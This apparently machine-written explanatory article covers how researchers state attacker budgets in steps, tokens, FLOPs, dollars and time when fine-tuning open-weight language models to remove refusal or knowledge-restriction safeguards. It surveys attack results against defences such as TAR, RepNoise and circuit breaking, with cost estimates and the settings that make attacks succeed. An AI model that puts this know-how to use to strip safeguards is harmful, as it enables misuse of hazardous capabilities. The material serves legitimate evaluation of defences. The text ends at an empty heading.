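# Units for stating attacker budgets against open-weight safeguards: steps, tokens, FLOPs, dollars and time

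## Open-weight safeguards, tampering and the idea of an attacker budget

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and change. In a large language model, the weights are billions of numbers that determine what text the model produces for a given input. Some developers train safeguards into the weights before release, so that the model declines to help with tasks such as building a weapon, or lacks the knowledge to help. Anyone who has the weights can then try to remove the safeguard by training the model further. Tampering means changing a model's weights or internal activations, in this case to defeat a safeguard.

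Researchers working on tamper-resistant safeguards try to make them harder to remove, and usually report a number, such as how many training steps or million tokens of hostile text a safeguard survived. Such a statement is a durability claim, and the resources it assumes the attacker will use are the attacker budget. Budgets come in many units, including steps, examples, tokens, arithmetic operations, hours on a chip, dollars and an expert's working time. Claims in different units are hard to compare, and even those in the same unit can describe very different amounts of effort.

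### Refusal and ignorance

The developer of a closed model runs it on its own servers and gives users access through a chatbot or a programming interface. It can see who uses the model for what, and it can update or withdraw the model. An open-weight model, by contrast, is a downloadable file that nobody can recall (CTC at West Point, *Guardrails Under Test*). Much of the protection around closed models also sits outside the model, in access rules and in filters on inputs and outputs. According to *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), these protections don't carry over to open weights because malicious users run the model themselves. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but users can trivially switch it off (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, 2026). The same review notes that when an April 2025 update made GPT-4o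 excessively sycophantic, OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI can't do this for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had over three million downloads a month when the review was written.

The remaining safeguards are inside the weights, and durability claims concern two kinds, refusal and knowledge restriction. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) covers both. Under refusal, the model can answer a harmful request but declines to. Under knowledge restriction, it does not produce the hazardous knowledge at all. The usual test for this is WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge without containing it. A developer can pursue knowledge restriction after training, with "unlearning" methods that suppress what the model has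 learned, or before it, by removing the relevant documents from the pretraining data (the text from which the model first learns). Some models combine refusal with filtered data. For example, the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025) describes refusal training on top of pretraining data from which the company had filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. OpenAI also acknowledges in the card that once determined attackers fine-tune the released models, it can neither add mitigations nor revoke access.

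The two kinds of safeguard set an attacker different tasks. A model trained to refuse still contains the answer, so the attacker only has to change whether it gives it. A model that was never trained on the material has to be taught it, so the attacker needs text that contains it. Unlearning nominally belongs to the second kind but in practice often behaves like the first. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing post-training safeguards struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, and attributes this to their failure to change the model's internal knowledge deeply. The paper's own models, with 6.9 billion parameters and filtered pretraining data, showed substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps. They could still use hazardous information when someone put the text in the prompt, so the result does not measure resistance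 to an attacker who already has the right documents. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), from Thinking Machines Lab, which had just released two open-weight models, still calls the reduction of dangerous knowledge an active research question.

### What happens in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a new and usually much smaller dataset. In an attack on refusals, each training example is typically a harmful request paired with a response that complies with it. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability assigned to the token that actually follows, so it is lower when the model gives those tokens more probability. Training lowers the loss. The person running it may compute the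 loss on every token or only on those in the response, so it helps to distinguish processed tokens, which are all those that run through the model, from supervised tokens, which are the subset that counts towards the loss.

Training software works through the examples in batches. For each batch it calculates the gradient, a list that shows for every trainable weight how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. The optimizer, the part of the software that changes the weights, then moves them in the direction that lowers the loss. One such update is a step. In its simplest form:

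θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η gₜ

Here θₜ is the weights after *t* steps, gₜ is the gradient on the current batch, and η is the learning rate, which scales how far the step moves the weights. Common optimizers rescale the gradient using its recent history, but the learning rate still scales the step.

A batch can be split across several devices, and each device can add up gradients over several rounds before the optimizer updates the weights. The number of examples used in one step, called the effective batch size, is therefore the per-device batch size times the number of devices times the number of accumulation rounds. An epoch is one pass through the whole dataset.

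*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) shows how these terms fit together. Its simulated attacker trained on 9,000 harmful request-response pairs for three epochs, with an effective batch size of eight. That makes 27,000 example passes, or 3,375 steps at eight examples per step. With an effective batch size of 64, the same data and number of epochs would have taken about 420 steps. The two runs would not necessarily do the same damage, which depends on the learning rate and on whether the batch exceeds the critical batch size, above which larger batches save few steps. But a safeguard that survived the first run would have withstood eight times as many steps as one that survived the second. A step count also omits the learning rate. Zloczower and colleagues ran every attack at three peak learning rates, the highest ten times the lowest, and all three runs count as 3,375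 steps.

Steps also differ in which weights they update. Full-parameter training updates every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. It replaces a *d* × *k* weight matrix *W* with *W* + *BA*, where *B* is *d* × *r*, *A* is *r* × *k*, and *r* is small. If *d* and *k* are both 4,096 and *r* is 16, the attacker trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, less than 1%. LoRA mainly reduces memory use, because the optimizer stores extra values for each number it trains. It reduces computation much less, because every token still passes through the full model. Zloczower and colleagues used LoRA throughout, while O'Brien and colleagues averaged over two full-parameter and two LoRA attacks.

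### Why a durability claim needs a budget

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, set out the aim of this research in terms of cost. A model should be so expensive to adapt to a harmful task that an adversary "would rather start from scratch than use the pretrained model". They wrote the attacker's saving in compute as a difference:

saving(*p*) = *C*(random weights, *p*) − *C*(released weights, *p*)

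*C* is the resources needed to train the model to performance *p* on the harmful task. An ideal safeguard reduces the saving to zero. They suggested FLOPs (floating-point operations, a count of arithmetic), training steps, hyperparameters searched and wall-clock time as units for *C*, but did not choose between them. Their experiments, on a very small language model, instead measured how much data the attacker needs.

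Two years later, *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) made the budget explicit and counted it in steps. The defender sets φ, the highest acceptable harmfulness score. Resistance is strong if the score stays at or below φ however many steps the attacker takes, and weak if it stays there only up to some number of steps, which the defender tries to raise above the attacker's budget.

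We should expect only the weak kind, because an attacker with full access can set the weights to any values, including those of a model that never had the safeguard. The open question is how hard such values are to find. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes the safeguards of any model, and that a defence can at best make the process "sufficiently onerous". A claim that a safeguard is tamper-resistant is therefore either false or incomplete if it doesn't state how much tampering the safeguard withstands.

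The experiments mostly agree that tampering can weaken safeguards. Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, five of them with added defences. For every model, at least one attack produced a harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 while lowering the score on a test of general ability by at most 10%. The limit on lost ability matters because an attacker gains little from a model that complies with every request but can no longer give competent answers. Zloczower and colleagues applied six defences to four models, and all 72 of their attacks on defended models left harmfulness higher than at release, by 0.372 on average on the same kind of scale. For one combination of defence and model, harmfulness never rose above 0.069, but that model started with much lower general ability than the undefended model, and it is unknown whether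 the defence would hold beyond three epochs. Newer papers also tend to claim only that their defences delay attacks. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), for example, presents a defence that slows harmful fine-tuning without preventing it.

One family of defences also has a mathematical limit. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, define training-time safety as the number of steps an attacker needs to make a model harmful without degrading its original performance. They study methods that raise this number by reshaping the weights so that training is very slow but the model's outputs stay the same. They prove that an attacker who knows enough about the method can restore fast training with a linear increase in model size. The theorem covers a broad class of methods, including their own, but not every safeguard.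 Data filtering, for example, works differently.

Attacker budgets also have a natural upper limit, because an attacker who can pay for pretraining can train a model without safeguards instead of tampering with one. Tamirisa and colleagues therefore assume a "compute-bounded" adversary who will not spend a significant fraction of the pretraining compute, and they give 500 steps as an example. Rosati and colleagues likewise exclude attackers who could train a model from scratch or distill the existing one, which means training a new model to copy its outputs.

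That ceiling is far above the budgets tested so far. OpenAI reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained their models on 550 billion tokens and attacked them with 305 million, which by their comparison was one of the longest attacks in the literature. Pretraining from scratch would still take about 1,800 times as many tokens as that attack. In practice the ceiling may be much lower. Henderson and colleagues observe that access restrictions fail once an equally capable open model exists elsewhere. The same applies to tamper resistance, because no rational attacker would spend more on breaking one model than on adopting another.

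The difficulty of an attack also probably doesn't grow in proportion to the number of steps. O'Brien and colleagues say of their own result that someone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the hardware, code and skill for several thousand. The extra steps cost very little. They suspect that good data is the main bottleneck for an attacker who has to teach a model something new, and note that the WMDP datasets and evaluations cost over $200,000 to make. Nobody has established how the effort of building such a dataset relates to the damage it does. If data is the bottleneck, a step count measures one of the attacker's smaller expenses.

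### From steps to dollars

The units that describe a single training run can be converted in sequence, but each conversion requires information that the previous unit does not contain.

| Conversion | Relation | Extra information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Steps (*S*) to example passes (*E*) | *E* = *S* × *B* | Effective batch size *B* |
| Example passes to processed tokens (*T*) | *T* = *E* × *L* | Average tokens per example *L*, after any cutting or padding |
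| Processed tokens to FLOPs (*F*) | *F* = *T* × *c* | Operations per token *c*, which depends on the model's size and on full-parameter training or LoRA |
| FLOPs to GPU-hours (*G*) | *G* = *F* / (3,600 × *R* × *u*) | The chip's peak rate *R* in operations per second, and the utilization *u*, the share of that peak the run achieves |
| GPU-hours to dollars (*D*) | *D* = *G* × *q* | Price *q* of one GPU-hour |

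The full conversion from steps to dollars is *D* = *S* × *B* × *L* × *c* × *q* / (3,600 × *R* × *u*). A durability claim that gives only *S* leaves the other six quantities unspecified. Wall-clock time is the number of GPU-hours divided by the number of chips running at once. The formula gives the cost of one run and excludes failed runs, the dataset and the attacker's own time.

O'Brien and colleagues publish enough detail to convert their attack budget between most of these units. They used a batch size of 16 and a context window of 2,048 tokens, so a full step processes 32,768 tokens. Dividing the attack's 305 million tokens by that gives about 9,300 steps, which is consistent with their rounded figure of 10,000. The attack took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, or 34 GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, that is roughly $100.

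Casper and colleagues remark that attacks of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. This doesn't match the seventeen-hour run, but it can hold for other runs, because thousands of steps on short examples, with small batches and a small model, take far less compute than thousands of steps on full 2,048-token windows.

The same review lists the use of multiple metrics for tampering attacks ("tokens, steps, compute, effort, etc") among the evaluation problems that current toolkits do not fully address. Its own summary of the field mixes units. It says that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of *examples* of hostile fine-tuning, while independent testers find that the best defences withstand only several hundred *steps*. Hossain and colleagues, who may have used an earlier draft of the review, give both figures in steps, which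 makes the gap look like a factor of ten or a hundred. But 300 steps at an effective batch size of 16 are 4,800 example passes, which is already in the thousands. Defences may well fare worse in independent tests, and there is separate evidence that they do, but nobody can tell how much worse from these two figures without the batch sizes.

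## How much data a fine-tuning step contains: batch size, sequence length and tokens

There is no standard amount of text per step. When O'Brien and colleagues pretrained their model, each step covered 4,194,304 tokens (2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens). In their fine-tuning attack on the same model, each step covered 16 sequences of at most 2,048 tokens, which is at most 1/128 as much text. The attack's 10,000 steps contained about as much text as 73 pretraining steps.

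Converting steps into tokens requires the effective batch size and the average number of tokens per example, and a budget in steps gives neither. The effective batch size is also easy to misread. Training software is typically configured with the batch size per device, because that determines whether a run fits in memory, so people often have that number at hand when they write up the settings. The effective batch size also depends on the number of devices and accumulation rounds. In the pretraining runs above, each GPU handled 32 sequences at a time, but the effective batch was 64 times larger. An attack of 500 steps with a "per-device batch size of 8" could mean 4,000 example passes on one device without accumulation, or 128,000 on eight devices with four rounds each.

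If a paper gives the dataset size and the number of epochs and steps, a reader can calculate the batch size. In a smaller experiment, O'Brien and colleagues trained on 3,900 examples for five epochs in 1,218 steps. That is 19,500 example passes, or about 16 per step, which matches the batch size they state.

### How TAR's budget went from thousands of steps to hundreds

Tamirisa and colleagues reduced the attacker budget they described between the first version of their paper, posted in August 2024, and the last, posted in February 2025. Their defence, TAR (tampering attack resistance), trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks so that real ones make little progress. In an earlier version, they described a "compute-bounded" attacker with reasonable limits, "such as fine-tuning for 1,000 to 5,000 steps". In the final version, the example is 500 steps. They also wrote in the earlier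 abstract that adversaries could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning", but changed "thousands" to "hundreds" in the abstract published at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference.

An appendix explains why the later results use 500 steps. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, had repeated some of the attacks with the training data in different random orders, and found that the outcome at 1,000 steps varied. Tamirisa and colleagues then discovered that their data-loading software had been replacing the random seeds they set with a default one, so their test attacks had used only data orders already used to train the defence. After fixing this, they saw the same variation at 1,000 steps. At 500 steps, resistance was consistent across data orders in nearly all attacks, so they reported results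 at that length. The appendix does not mention the change in the abstract.

Neither budget determines the amount of data. The final paper's 500-step attacks use batch sizes of 32, 64 and 128, giving 16,000, 32,000 or 64,000 example passes. For the version of TAR that protects refusals, Tamirisa and colleagues counted epochs instead. Those attacks went through 541 harmful chats ten times, for a total of 5,410 example passes. This takes about 170 steps at a batch size of 32, or 340 at a batch size of 16. The largest attack on restricted knowledge therefore used about twelve times as many example passes as the attacks on refusal.

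It's harder to show from these experiments that the extra data made a difference. Two of the original 1,000-step attacks differed only in batch size. Tamirisa and colleagues reported that the attack with a batch size of 32 left accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions at about the 25% expected from guessing, while the attack with a batch size of 64 raised it to about 45%. But when Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, the best run of each exceeded 60%, so the original gap may have been mostly luck.

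### Ranking attacks by steps and by example passes

O'Brien and colleagues compared the size of their attack with those in ten earlier papers, all of which used fine-tuning to recover dual-use biology knowledge from language models with at least a billion parameters. For each paper, they listed the largest number of unique examples, the largest batch size and the largest number of steps in any experiment. The papers are by Tamirisa, Qi, Fan, Hu, Sheshadri, Che, Łucki, Qian and Muhamed, each with colleagues, and by Deeb and Roger.

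The last two columns below are additions. One shows example passes, which are steps times batch size. The other shows the average number of times an attack used each example, which is example passes divided by the number of unique examples.

| Paper | Unique examples | Batch size | Steps | Example passes | Passes per unique example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 80,000 | 16 | 10,000 | 160,000 | 2.0 |
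| Łucki and colleagues | 1,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3.0 |
| Deeb and Roger | 628 | 4 | 1,570 | 6,280 | 10.0 |
| Qian and colleagues | 735 | 4 | 1,470 | 5,880 | 8.0 |
| Qi and colleagues | 50,000 | 64 | 1,000 | 64,000 | 1.3 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | 54,258 | 128 | 500 | 64,000 | 1.2 |
| Muhamed and colleagues | 1,273 | 32 | 398 | 12,736 | 10.0 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 | 20.0 |
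| Che and colleagues | 128 | 64 | 16 | 1,024 | 8.0 |
| Fan and colleagues | 20 | 4 | 15 | 60 | 3.0 |
| Hu and colleagues | 15 | 4 | 8 | 32 | 2.1 |

The attack by O'Brien and colleagues uses 20 times as many steps as the one by Tamirisa and colleagues, but only 2.5 times as many example passes. The attack by Łucki and colleagues ranks second by steps but seventh by example passes, with six times as many steps as the Tamirisa attack and about a twentieth as many example passes.

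The three maxima in a row may come from different experiments, in which case the figures calculated from them describe a run that nobody carried out. This is partly true of the row for Tamirisa and colleagues. The 54,258 unique examples come from the simulated attacks used in training the defence. Those attacks lasted 64 steps at a batch size of 64, so each could use at most 4,096 examples. The batch size of 128 comes from separate test attacks of 500 steps. The 64,000 example passes are correct for those test attacks, but the 1.2 in the last column is meaningless because it combines figures from the two kinds of attack.

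The figures in most of the other rows look more consistent. The last column is usually a whole number or very close to one, as we'd expect if all three figures came from one run with a whole number of epochs. For example, 3,000 steps at a batch size of one is exactly three passes through the 1,000 examples that Łucki and colleagues used. This pattern also suggests that the batch sizes in those rows are effective batch sizes, since per-device figures usually wouldn't give whole numbers.

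The table also shows how long the attacks ran rather than how long any safeguard lasted. O'Brien and colleagues point out that some attacks, including those by Qi and colleagues, ran much longer than they needed to succeed. They also mention an extensive attack by Wallace and colleagues (2025), which the table omits because that paper does not report the number of examples, the batch size or the number of steps.

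O'Brien and colleagues conclude that they used more steps, more unique examples and a larger product of steps and batch size than any of the related papers. Whether their product was the largest depends on the version of the TAR paper. In the earlier version, the longest attacks ran for 5,000 steps at a batch size of 64, which is 320,000 example passes, twice as many as O'Brien and colleagues used.

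Sequence length also changes the comparison. Tamirisa and colleagues packed their text into sequences of 256 tokens, so 64,000 example passes contain about 16 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million tokens. Their attack was larger by a factor of 20 in steps, 2.5 in example passes and about 19 in tokens. The step and token ratios are close only by coincidence. Tamirisa and colleagues used batches eight times as large, but their sequences were one-eighth as long, so a full step in either attack contains 32,768 tokens. Even the earlier 5,000-step attacks on TAR used only about 82 million tokens, roughly a quarter of what O'Brien and colleagues used.

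### What the filtered models withstood

The attack by O'Brien and colleagues ran for 10,000 steps, or two epochs over 80,000 unique examples. If every example had filled the context window, the total would have been 328 million tokens. The reported total is 305 million, 7% lower, possibly because the average example had about 1,900 tokens or because the step and example counts are rounded up.

Models can often answer WMDP's multiple-choice questions without the relevant knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer, for example, gets 46% of the biosecurity questions right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the answer options alone, which left 868. Before any attack, the model trained on unfiltered data scored 43.2% on these, and two models trained on filtered data scored 33.9% and 34.7%. The researchers also ran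 a harder test that left the answer options out of the prompt and compared the probability the model assigned to each possible answer.

The filtered models resisted fine-tuning better than models protected with circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text. O'Brien and colleagues report a more than tenfold improvement over such methods, based on the average score over their four runs, up to the full 10,000 steps. A real attacker would keep the best of the four, so the average somewhat overstates the strength of the defence. None of their models, including those with both filtered data and circuit breaking, resisted fine-tuning combined with a passage in the prompt that contained the answer.

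### Which tokens to count

Counting tokens avoids an ambiguity in example counts, which depend on how the text is divided. The biology texts in the attack by O'Brien and colleagues come from a collection of 24,453 documents released by the makers of WMDP. O'Brien and colleagues count 80,000 examples in it, while Tamirisa and colleagues count 598,933 because they cut the text into much shorter pieces. The largest of these figures is 24 times the smallest, but both example counts correspond to about 153 million tokens. Token counts may not always match this closely, since different models split the same text into tokens differently, but that discrepancy is small compared with a factor of 24.

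A token total can count the same text more than once. The 305 million tokens in the attack by O'Brien and colleagues are about 153 million unique tokens used twice. The total determines how much computation the attacker needs, while the number of unique tokens determines how much text the attacker has to find or write. The unique count is more informative for an attacker with plenty of chips but little suitable text.

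There is little evidence on how much repeated tokens contribute to an attack compared with new ones. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that when four models were trained beyond one epoch, their harmfulness scores either kept rising or stayed at the level fine-tuning had already raised them to. Where scores stayed level, the later epochs added to the budget without making the model more harmful. The experiment measured compliance with harmful requests, and repetition may well matter more when an attacker is teaching a model new facts. There is no basis for assuming a fixed conversion rate between repeated and unique tokens in either case.

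With chat data, the token count also depends on whether it includes all processed tokens or only supervised tokens, which are those used to compute the loss. Suppose each example has a 50-token request and a 150-token response, and the software computes the loss only on the response. It also pads every example with filler to 512 tokens so that all examples in a batch have the same length. Then 10,000 example passes contain 5.1 million processed tokens with padding, 2 million without it, and 1.5 million supervised tokens. All three are defensible token counts for the attack. The problem mostly disappears for continuous text such as scientific papers, because training normally computes the loss on almost every processed token.

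The choice of supervised tokens might also affect how well an attack works. Qi and colleagues attacked RepNoise, a defence that pushes a model's internal representations of harmful text towards random noise, using both the RepNoise researchers' training software and a widely used standard trainer. With the same model, data and hyperparameters, the standard trainer broke the defence more consistently. The two programs differed slightly in which tokens counted towards the loss, but also in other ways, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap came from the choice of tokens.

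Packing can make the step count misleading. It joins several short examples to fill each window instead of padding them, and the batch size then counts windows. If 541 chats average 200 tokens each, ten epochs at a batch size of 16 take about 340 steps without packing. Packed into windows of 2,048 tokens, the same ten epochs take about 40 steps. Both runs use the same chats and the same number of supervised tokens, but a safeguard that survived the first could be reported as withstanding more than eight times as many steps as one that survived the second.

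### Harmful text, harmless text and mixtures

Researchers often describe budgets in tokens "of hostile text" or "of biothreat-related text". If a share *h* of an attack's tokens is harmful, the number of harmful tokens is *h* times the total, but this number alone can be a poor guide to the attack's strength.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested attacks that spent 40% of their steps on hazardous text and 60% on text that the defence was supposed to leave alone. This mixed attack raised accuracy on the biosecurity questions to 58.7% on a version of TAR whose training had not included it, compared with an average of 44.9% over all 26 attacks. After they added the mixed attack to TAR's training, accuracy was 29.7%. O'Brien and colleagues also tried mixing harmless text from Wikipedia into their attack, and found that this did not make the attack more effective.

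Fine-tuning can break some safeguards without any hazardous text. O'Brien and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning with the same settings but used WikiText, a dataset of Wikipedia articles, instead of the biology text. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on the biosecurity questions did not change. Qi and colleagues found a similar weakness in TAR. They fine-tuned a protected model for 1,000 steps at a batch size of 64, once on text that TAR had trained it to forget and once on text that TAR had trained it to retain. Both runs largely restored its accuracy on the biosecurity questions.

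This fits the difference between suppressing knowledge and never having taught it. Suppressed knowledge is still in the weights, and almost any training may disturb whatever hides it, even training on unrelated text, for which a count of hazardous tokens would put the attacker's budget at zero. Unrelated text cannot supply knowledge that is absent, so a total that includes such text overstates the effort spent teaching it. A figure such as 300 million tokens is therefore informative about a filtered model only if the text is also described.

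The attacker's goal matters for the same reason. In their smaller experiment, with 19,500 example passes, O'Brien and colleagues tried to make two models with 1.7 billion parameters comply with harmful requests. Other researchers had trained one of these models on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the unfiltered one, even though the attack used about an eighth as many example passes as the one on biology knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering protects against behaviour that depends on precise knowledge, but does little against behaviour that mainly requires a certain style of response. The models in the two experiments also differed in size and training, so the comparison supports this explanation but doesn't settle it.

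### What tokens leave out

A token count does not depend on how the software groups text into batches or splits it into examples, so it measures data better than steps or example passes do. However, the count must separate unique tokens from repeated ones, and supervised tokens from those that are only processed. A token count also does not account for model size. Running 305 million tokens through a 69-billion-parameter model takes roughly ten times as much arithmetic as running them through the 6.9-billion-parameter models that O'Brien and colleagues attacked.

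A token count also doesn't measure the quality of the text, and it isn't always obvious what quality means. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite their biology collection to contain false information, then added the result to the last phase of pretraining to make the real knowledge harder to recover. Training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the biosecurity questions instead. They speculate that the models became familiar enough with biology writing to exploit weaknesses in the test. If so, some of the improvement after an attack on real documents could also come from this familiarity, and tokens that teach the model nothing true would still look effective.

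Counts of examples and tokens also leave out the learning rate. Qi and colleagues compared two attacks on TAR that differed only in how the learning rate changed during the run. Both used the same text and ran for 1,000 steps with a batch size of 64, so they had the same number of example passes (64,000) and tokens. One attack succeeded consistently, while the other had highly variable results and sometimes failed.

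## How far a fine-tuning step moves the model: learning rate, batch size, schedule and seed

A step has no fixed length. Two attacks can use the same text, the same batch size and the same number of steps, and one can still move the weights many times further than the other. The learning rate is the most obvious reason, and its effect depends on the optimizer. Most fine-tuning runs use Adam or its close variant AdamW, which rescale the gradient separately for each weight. Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, write Adam's update as:

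mₜ = β₁ mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁) gₜ

vₜ = β₂ vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂) gₜ²

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η mₜ / (√vₜ + ε)

Here *m* is a running average of the gradient and *v* is a running average of its square. The constants β₁ and β₂, both slightly below one, control how slowly the averages forget old gradients, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If a weight's gradient keeps the same sign and size, *m* and √*v* are about equal, so the weight moves by about η at every step, whether the gradient is large or small. After many steps it has moved by about the sum of the learning rates:

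summed learning rate = η₁ + η₂ + … + η_S

With a constant learning rate η, the learning rates summed over *S* steps come to η × *S*. Sixteen steps at 10⁻³ sum to 0.016, while 1,024 steps at 10⁻⁶ sum to about 0.001. The first attack takes 1/64 as many steps but could move each weight about 16 times as far.

Fine-tuning probably won't move every weight by the full summed learning rate, because gradients change from batch to batch and successive steps partly cancel. If a weight's gradient flips sign at random, its net movement after *S* steps at learning rate η is only about η√*S*. After 1,000 steps, it has moved about 32η, compared with 1,000η for a weight whose gradient never changes sign. Most weights presumably fall in between. Distance is also a poor measure of damage, since a long move in an irrelevant direction may leave a safeguard intact, and very large steps wreck the model before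 they make it useful. Comparing summed learning rates can show that two "1,000-step" attacks are very different, but the sum isn't a unit of attacker budget.

The learning rate is even less informative for comparing LoRA with full-parameter training. In LoRA, it applies to the added matrices *B* and *A*, so how far the combined matrix moves also depends on their sizes.

### Warmup and decay

Many runs change the learning rate as they go. Warmup raises it from near zero to its peak over the first steps, which protects the model from large early moves. Decay then lowers it again, often along half a cosine wave. For a run of *S* steps with peak η and *W* steps of linear warmup, the sums are approximately:

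| Schedule | Summed learning rate |
|---|---|
| Constant | η*S* |
| Warmup, then constant | η(*S* − *W*/2) |
| Warmup, then cosine decay to zero | η*S*/2 |

The learning rate a paper lists is normally the peak, so a reader who doesn't know the schedule can misjudge the sum of the learning rates over all steps by a factor of two. The schedule also determines when during training the model moves, which matters for at least one safeguard.

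### Trading steps for data

Batch size also changes what a step achieves. The gradient from a batch is an estimate of the gradient over all the data, and smaller batches give noisier estimates. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out how much this noise reduces the progress made in each step.

Let *G* be the gradient over all the data, Σ the covariance of the gradients from single examples, and *H* the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves. A batch of *B* examples gives an estimate with mean *G* and covariance Σ/*B*. To second order, a step of size ε in the direction of this estimate changes the expected loss by:

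−ε|*G*|² + ½ε² (*G*ᵀ*HG* + tr(*H*Σ)/*B*)

The first term is the gain from moving downhill. The second is the loss from overshooting, and noise makes it larger when the batch is small. With the best choice of ε, the improvement per step is:

Δ*L*(*B*) = Δ*L*_max / (1 + *B*_noise/*B*), where *B*_noise = tr(*H*Σ) / *G*ᵀ*HG*

Δ*L*_max is the improvement that a noise-free gradient would give. Suppose for simplicity that *B*_noise stays constant during the run. The number of steps needed to reach a given loss is then *S* = *S*_min(1 + *B*_noise/*B*), where *S*_min is the number needed with unlimited batches. Multiplying by *B* gives the number of example passes, *E* = *E*_min(1 + *B*/*B*_noise), where *E*_min = *S*_min × *B*_noise is the number needed with very small batches. These two equations combine into one:

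(*S*/*S*_min − 1)(*E*/*E*_min − 1) = 1

The critical batch size is *E*_min/*S*_min. A run at that batch size needs twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of example passes. *B*_noise changes during training, but McCandlish and colleagues obtained the same relation by averaging over the run, and it fitted most of their experiments well.

Suppose an attack needs at least 100 steps and at least 1,600 example passes to break a safeguard. Its critical batch size is then 16.

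| Batch size | Steps needed | Example passes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,700 | 1,700 |
| 4 | 500 | 2,000 |
| 16 | 200 | 3,200 |
| 64 | 125 | 8,000 |
| 128 | about 113 | 14,400 |

This safeguard would survive 1,000 steps at a batch size of one and fail within 120 at a batch size of 128. Counting example passes instead of steps has the opposite bias, making the safeguard look weakest against small batches. The number of example passes needed to break the safeguard is nearly constant only well below the critical batch size, while the number of steps needed is nearly constant only well above it. We'd therefore need to know the attack's critical batch size to choose the right unit.

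The formula also assumes that the attacker uses the best learning rate for each batch size and that success means reaching a certain loss. Safeguard evaluations often fix the learning rate and measure harmfulness, which may not follow the loss closely.

### Critical batch sizes in language models

McCandlish and colleagues found critical batch sizes ranging from about 20, for a small image model, to an estimated 10 million or more, for a system that played the video game Dota 2. The critical batch size typically grew by a factor of ten or more during a training run. Their only language model was an LSTM, an older type of network, trained from scratch. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?*, found much larger critical batch sizes with the Adam optimizer than with simpler gradient descent.

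Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured the critical batch size directly in the pretraining of OLMo 1B and OLMo 7B. They continued training saved copies of each model from different points in pretraining, running each copy at several batch sizes for 2 billion tokens to find the largest batch that did not noticeably worsen the loss. This definition is stricter than the one above, which allows twice the minimum amount of data. The critical batch size was close to zero at the start of pretraining, rose quickly, and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each. The noise estimate that McCandlish and colleagues had recommended, which takes little compute, was too low by several orders of magnitude. Merrill and colleagues then trained OLMo 1B again, increasing the batch size during the run, and reached a slightly better loss with 43% fewer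 steps.

That plateau, about 16.8 million tokens per step, may well not apply to fine-tuning. When an attacker trains a model to stop refusing, the examples all push it in much the same direction, so a small batch may already give a good gradient. Documents that teach unrelated facts probably push it in less similar directions, which would make larger batches useful. This is a guess from the theory, and none of these three papers measured the critical batch size of an attack on a safeguard. If the plateau did apply, every attack described so far would be far below the critical batch size, and tokens would be a much better unit than steps. A full step of the attack by O'Brien and colleagues, for example, uses 32,768 tokens, 1/512 of the plateau.

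The closest evidence comes from Marek and colleagues, who argue that very small batches work well if the other settings are right. In their pretraining experiments, a batch size of one matched or beat larger batches given the same amount of computation. They also ran one fine-tuning experiment, training Gemma 3 4B on mathematics problems for five epochs and trying eight learning rates with each method. With Adam, reducing the batch size from 16 to one did not hurt performance, so the small-batch run took 16 times as many steps to get a comparable result from the same data. If attacks on safeguards behave the same way, an evaluator could raise a step count sixteenfold without making the attack any stronger.

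One setting they had to change was β₂. They recommend keeping its memory constant in tokens by changing β₂ to β₂^(*B*\*/*B*) when the batch size goes from *B* to *B*\*. In the fine-tuning experiment, this raised β₂ from 0.95 to 0.997. Someone who reduces the batch size without adjusting β₂ may get a weak attack and mistake it for a strong defence.

### Scaling the learning rate with the batch size

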